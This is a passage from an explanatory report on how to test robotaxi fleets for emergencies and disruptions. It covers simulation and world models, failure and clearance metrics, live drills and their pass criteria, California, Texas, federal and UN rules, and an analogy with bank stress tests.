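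Replaying a recorded drive works only while the simulated car does roughly what the original car did. If the new software stops earlier, the recorded officer will keep waving at the spot where the original car was. The simulator then needs models of how people would respond, and these may be wrong.

Replaying an incident in a test can encourage narrow fixes. A self-driving car that passes an exact copy of the incident may still fail if the traffic cones are two meters farther to the left. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the light, positions and timing. They can also run the same scene without the disruption to measure how much more often the car fails with it.

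Developers can use a driving world model to simulate scenes that no car has recorded. This type of AI model generates what a car's sensors would detect as the car moves. Waymo (2026) describes one that produces both camera images and lidar data and is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. The published examples include a flooded street with floating furniture, an escape from a fire, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

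Engineers can change the weather, road layout, traffic signals and behavior of other road users in a simulation, making some of these changes by typing instructions. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have detected. A bystander's recording of a crash scene could become a test, even if no robotaxi was there. Developers can use the same scenes for training, but scenes that a model has trained on are a poor test of it.

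A simulated scene can look realistic and still be an unrealistic test. The water may look right but have the wrong depth, or a generated officer may make a gesture that no real officer would use. Waymo also acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain the longer a simulation runs. A more efficient version of the model allows longer scenes, but a traffic jam in a blackout can last for hours.

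Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how well behavior in generated scenes predicts behavior on the road. Nine months after the announcement, a Waymo car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco. The simulated floods may still have been accurate, since Waymo may not have tested that situation or may have found the problem but not yet fixed it.

### What to measure

Tests need to record more than a pass or fail for each scene, because much of the harm depends on what happens after a car stops. Four measures would cover most of the ways disruption causes harm.

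The basic measure is still the failure ratio, so every test under disrupted conditions needs a matching test under ordinary conditions. Human drivers could be tested on the same scenes in a simulator to provide the missing human ratio for harmful stops, although people may drive differently when they know nobody can get hurt.

The time to clear the road can matter as much as the number of failures. The two are linked by a simple formula:

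average number of cars blocking the road = failures per hour × hours to clear each one

Suppose 800 cars in a blackout each cross 25 junctions an hour and fail at 0.5% of them, which makes 100 failures an hour. With the same failure rate, about three cars are blocking the road at any moment if each takes two minutes to clear, but 50 are if each takes half an hour. Testers should also report the slowest cases, since an average of two minutes can include a car that blocks a fire crew for an hour.

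Counting how many systems fail together shows whether a city or hospital would run out of spare capacity. For example, a company could report how often more than ten of its simulated cars stop in the same district within ten minutes. Regulators could also count joint failures across several companies' software, which would test the difficulty model.

Testers can judge whether the human backup will cope by measuring help requests per hour at the peak. This requires simulating the whole fleet, not just one car, with a realistic number of assistants who take longer than usual to answer each request.

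Similar measures work outside driving. A hospital could record the peak number of alerts per nurse. The company behind a software agent could measure how long a false answer goes uncorrected.

### When the simulator has the same blind spots

The main objection to these tests is that people can simulate only what they have thought of. If a company's engineers never considered that a person might be under a car, that situation may be missing from both the driving software and the simulator. The software would then pass every test. This is a form of correlated failure, because the test is weakest in the same places as the system it checks.

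More simulation does not solve the problem. Let m be the share of real disrupted encounters that are unlike anything in the simulator. After n clean runs, and on the pessimistic assumption that the car fails in every encounter the simulator leaves out, the upper limit on the failure rate is about

m + (1 − m) × 3/n

If m is 2%, then 100,000 clean runs give a limit of about 2%, and so do a million.

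One reply is that a simulated failure can be useful even if a simulated record without failures is not, because engineers can examine the failure and decide whether it could happen on the road. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for certifying that a system is safe.

Outside testers can also help, because they may have different blind spots. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware without examining its internal workings and still found the roundabout fault, which Autoware's developers then fixed. But if outsiders rely on the same public datasets and simulators as the company, they will miss some of the same problems.

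Testing with real equipment removes some of the simulator's assumptions. On the Michigan test track, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and had several collisions, much as in the simulation. The test still excluded the car's perception, so the results match the simulation only for planning and movement. Live exercises with real emergency crews can test more, but each scene costs much more to run.

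Developers can also compare the simulator with reality. The simulated human drivers at Michigan crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real crash records. This close agreement is partly built in, because the researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics. A stricter check would use events that the simulator's builders had not seen. For example, they could run the December 2025 power cut in a simulator built the month before and see whether the cars pile up at dark junctions.

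The same approach can put an upper limit on m. An independent group could collect new disrupted scenes from police, fire crews and dashcams, and check whether the simulator could have produced the important features of each. If it could have done so for all of 300 randomly chosen scenes, the 3/n rule would put m below 1%. The sample would have to include scenes where nothing went wrong, as well as those that made the news.

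## Emergency drills and legal requirements

A simulator can estimate how many remote assistants a fleet would need in a blackout, but the estimate has to rest on the assumptions that the assistants are at their desks, the telephone line works and a tow truck can get through. The earlier estimate of nearly five hours to retrieve 63 cars was based on ten crews, and a company could halve it by changing that number to 20.

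In a live exercise, people can measure these things instead of assuming them. They may also find faults so ordinary that nobody would think to simulate them. In Wuhan, a stranded passenger's calls to the help number on the car's screen ended automatically. A few dozen simultaneous test calls might have revealed that fault. A firefighter may report "the white car outside the bakery" to an operator who has to find it among 800 others. The firefighter also needs to know how to take control of the car.

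Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by automated vehicles, and cities that have come to depend on those vehicles. Smith thinks this planning must involve local officials, who are often among the best informed people in the field but have the least power. In late 2024, a now-defunct US Department of Transportation advisory committee also recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies.

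*First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas summit in April 2024 where Waymo and Cruise demonstrated their vehicles. The project also produced a guide for responders and a catalogue of situations, such as crash investigations and traffic direction. One of the keynote speakers was William White, the Austin police officer who complained two years later that Waymos often missed hand signals. A demonstration can teach responders how a car is supposed to behave, but it doesn't test what the company does when hundreds of cars need help.

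In the San Francisco Bay Area, SFCTA plans to use a federal grant to work with its counterpart in Contra Costa County on communication protocols and action plans for major emergencies. It has asked Waymo and city agencies to take part. SFCTA did not mention a live exercise in its March 2026 announcement, although one would be a natural way to test the protocols.

### A drill for a robotaxi fleet

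A drill modeled on the San Francisco blackout could put 40 driverless cars, each with a staff member aboard who can stop it, in a few closed blocks at night. A simulator would add help requests from 800 imaginary cars. The company's regular assistants would answer all the requests without knowing which came from real cars. The city would give the company a range of dates but not the hour or the scenario, so that the company could not bring in extra staff. Any real emergency would end the drill.

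| Minute | Event | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The city turns off the signals at six junctions | No car blocks a junction for two minutes or more |
| 10 | The 800 simulated cars start to request help | Assistants answer 95% of requests within a minute and put cars that block a lane first |
| 25 | Engineers disconnect half the real cars from the network for ten minutes | Each disconnected car keeps driving safely or leaves the traffic lane within two minutes |
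| 40 | A dispatcher orders the fleet away from a mock fire | The company instructs its fleet within two minutes*, and the last car leaves within ten |
| 50 | A fire engine meets a stopped car, and its crew uses both the hotline and the car's intercom | A person answers each within 30 seconds*, and the lane is clear within three minutes |
| 60 | An officer directs cars through the oncoming lane | Every car follows the officer's signals, and none restarts early |
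| 75 | Five cars act as if their batteries were flat | The company removes each within 30 minutes without help from police or firefighters |

The asterisks mark limits in California law. The other limits are illustrative, and a city would have to set its own based on how long its emergency crews can wait.

The events overlap on purpose, because a team that can handle each one alone may fail when it is already behind. In the earlier queue example, 70 assistants receiving 2,400 two-minute requests an hour would start to miss the one-minute target after about seven minutes.

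One drill is still a small sample. If a company answers ten test calls in time, as many as 26% of its calls could be late, by the same 95% standard as before. Sixty timely answers would lower that limit to about 5%. Calls are cheap, so a city could make 60 unannounced ones over a year, some on busy nights.

A drill with forty cars on closed streets can't reproduce citywide gridlock, and people may be more careful when they know someone is watching. But the drill's measurements can make the simulator more realistic. If crews took 70 minutes to remove each car instead of the assumed 45, ten crews would need more than seven hours for the 63 retrievals.

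### California's time limits

California's requirements are the most specific of those discussed here. *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (Ting, 2024) set rules, effective July 1, 2026, for companies whose cars operate with no human driver aboard. A company must keep a free telephone line open to emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and a human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Officials beside a passenger car must be able to reach an operator through its intercom just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilize the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

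The 30-second limit would have mattered in the blackout, when one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If those calls had arrived at random and each had taken five minutes to handle, one operator would have answered about half of them late, two operators about 9%, and three about 1%. Real calls come in bursts, and other officials would call too, but a few people who do nothing else could probably handle most of the load. The company would have to keep them on the hotline even while requests from its cars pile up.

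The law also lets emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A company could comply by sending the instruction in 90 seconds, even if a stuck car then blocks the street for an hour, so the drill sets a separate time limit for the last car to leave.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cannot renew a permit or approve wider operations unless the company certifies that it meets the hotline, intercom and manual-override rules. The certification is the company's own statement, not a test result, and the statute does not require it to cover the two-minute rule.

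The DMV's April 2026 regulations also require companies to tell responders how to deal with a vehicle and remove it from the road, and to support responders' training, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Robot Report adds that the regulations set licensing and training standards for remote staff. These rules prepare people for a disruption but do not require companies to show that their fleets can cope with one.

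According to the California State Assembly paper, the regulations require a company to test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can test or deploy the car without one. At the hypothetical rate of one emergency scene per 5,000 miles, that testing would include about ten scenes, as small a sample as the ten test calls.

Reports of immobilized vehicles may eventually be more informative. Each report must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped at the same time as other cars from the same company. Regulators could use these reports to count failures but not to calculate a failure rate.

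California made its strongest demand for evidence after cars had failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's freeway ban on Waymo will last until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This requirement to show performance applies to only one company and one kind of road.

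The quality of that evidence matters because problems recurred after earlier fixes. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Federal regulators face the same problem with Waymo's failure to stop for school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had fully deployed its corrective software. Before lifting a restriction, a regulator could ask the company to pass a varied set of staged scenes rather than rely on its description of the update.

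### Texas, federal and UN rules

Texas's 2026 robotaxi rules require emergency response plans and introduce licensing and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024) sets out a standard framework for such a plan. Plans are useful because crews need to know how to disable a car before they reach a crash, but listing a hotline in a plan doesn't show that anyone answers it.

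At the federal level, NHTSA used its July 2026 letter about interference with first responders to call developers to meetings by the end of that month. There appears to be no public account of what the developers proposed. On July 30, the agency announced a package of measures, including interim guidance. The guidance, described in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), explains how to apply for exemptions from vehicle safety standards but does not set requirements for emergency scenes.

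Separate guidance may come closer. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release drafts topic by topic and accept comments for at least a year. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) lists emergency responders and remote assistance among the topics. In September, NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, responded with *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which argues that any national framework must also meet the needs of first responders. Such guidance is advisory, so a company could ignore it without breaking a rule.

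NHTSA has also started work on binding performance requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presents this work as an effort to address recent mishaps. Federal law requires such standards to be practicable and objective, which makes a test of hand signals hard to write. To be objective, a requirement that the car obey an officer would have to specify the gesture, the distance, the lighting and how quickly the car must respond.

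A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July would go further. Fischer reports that it would apply limits like California's nationwide, with 30 seconds to answer a hotline and two minutes to comply with an emergency zone. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles must support responders. Those standards could require evidence of performance instead of a plan, depending on how the agency wrote them.

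Federal action could also weaken state rules. The transportation secretary has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws. California's statute already gives way to conflicting NHTSA regulations.

The closest international rule is a United Nations regulation adopted on June 24, 2026, together with a matching global technical regulation. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favor. According to NHTSA, the draft technical regulation covered companies' testing and their monitoring of vehicles after deployment. It also required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A company therefore has to provide evidence of performance, but NHTSA's summary lists no separate requirement for disrupted scenes. A safety case could include or omit a citywide blackout, depending on what the company and its assessors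 consider relevant.

### What bank stress tests offer

Bank regulators have a method for testing many companies against the same disaster. In a stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession, perhaps with high unemployment and falling house prices, and estimates what each large bank would lose. In simplified form,

capital ratio after the shock = (capital − losses) / risk-weighted assets

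Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. If a bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets lost $5 billion, its ratio of capital to these assets would be 7%, above the basic US minimum of 4.5%. If it lost $9 billion, its ratio would be 3%, and it would need another $1.5 billion to reach the minimum. In the first US test, in 2009, regulators examined 19 of the largest banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

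For robotaxis, a regulator could specify a blackout at 5 p.m. in December, with a third of the city's traffic signals out and the mobile network at half capacity. Every company would have to show that it had enough assistants and recovery crews. A shared scenario stops companies from choosing an easy one, and it can expose reserves that more than one company is counting on. Suppose three companies each need ten tow trucks, and all three contract with the same firm, which owns 12. Each company would pass if tested alone, but together they need 30 trucks, 18 more than the firm has.

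Bank tests are a poor guide to how one company's failure affects others. They have mostly assessed each bank separately, so they capture little of the harm a bank does to other banks when it sells assets in a hurry. A robotaxi test would have to test the companies together, because one company's stalled cars can trap another's.

A regulator can match the consequence to the size of the shortfall. If each car sent two requests an hour in the blackout, the 70 assistants in the queue example could support 700 cars at three minutes per request. The regulator could cap the fleet at 700 and let the company raise the cap by hiring staff or building cars that need less help. California's DMV already has the power to reduce a company's fleet in a given area.

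The comparison with banks is imperfect because capital can absorb almost any kind of loss, whereas spare tow trucks can't make up for a shortage of people to answer phones. Regulators can also estimate bank losses from past recessions, but they have seen very few blackouts in cities with many robotaxis. Their early estimates would be rough, and they would have to get many of the numbers from drills.

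The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock that AI causes or worsens. Testing all firms against the same scenario suits this risk because trading programs with similar models could all sell at once.

### The case against prescriptive tests

Developers can argue that fixed tests cost too much, reward rote learning and delay vehicles that are safer than human drivers. They can also point to their existing tests. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

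Requiring emergency drills could cause harm by delaying the expansion of robotaxi service. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, according to Focal News. Suppose human drivers have one such crash every 5 million miles, and a drill requirement delays an expansion that would have replaced 1 million miles of human driving a week. An eight-week delay would then lead to about 1.5 additional serious crashes, which a regulator would miss by counting only the harm that robotaxis do.

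But a drill does not have to stop existing service, and a company can avoid losing eight weeks by scheduling it early. The 95% figure is also an average over all driving, so it does not show how a fleet performs in a blackout. A sensible compromise would be to require a successful drill before a large increase in fleet size, because a larger fleet is more likely to overload the backup.

A stronger objection is that a company that knew the exact drill could prepare its cars for just those six junctions and that officer's gestures. Banks have the same incentive to adjust to a predictable recession scenario, which is one reason regulators change it from year to year. A city could also vary its drill each year and keep the details secret until it begins.

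In a related argument about exemptions, NHTSA found that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life are often impractical because the technology changes so quickly. That is a good reason not to specify which sensors a car must have or how many assistants a company must employ, but a weaker argument against limiting how long a car may block a fire engine, since the fire crew's needs do not change with the software.

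Whether drills cost too much depends on the size of the company. If a drill cost $500,000, an annual one in each of Waymo's 15 cities would cost $7.5 million, or about 29 cents a ride at half a million rides a week. A company with 100 cars in one city, each giving 20 rides a day, would pay about 68 cents a ride, and one with ten such cars would pay nearly $7. But ten cars are unlikely to jam a city or overwhelm its tow trucks, so regulators could require full drills only from large fleets, and just hotline checks and staged scenes from small ones.
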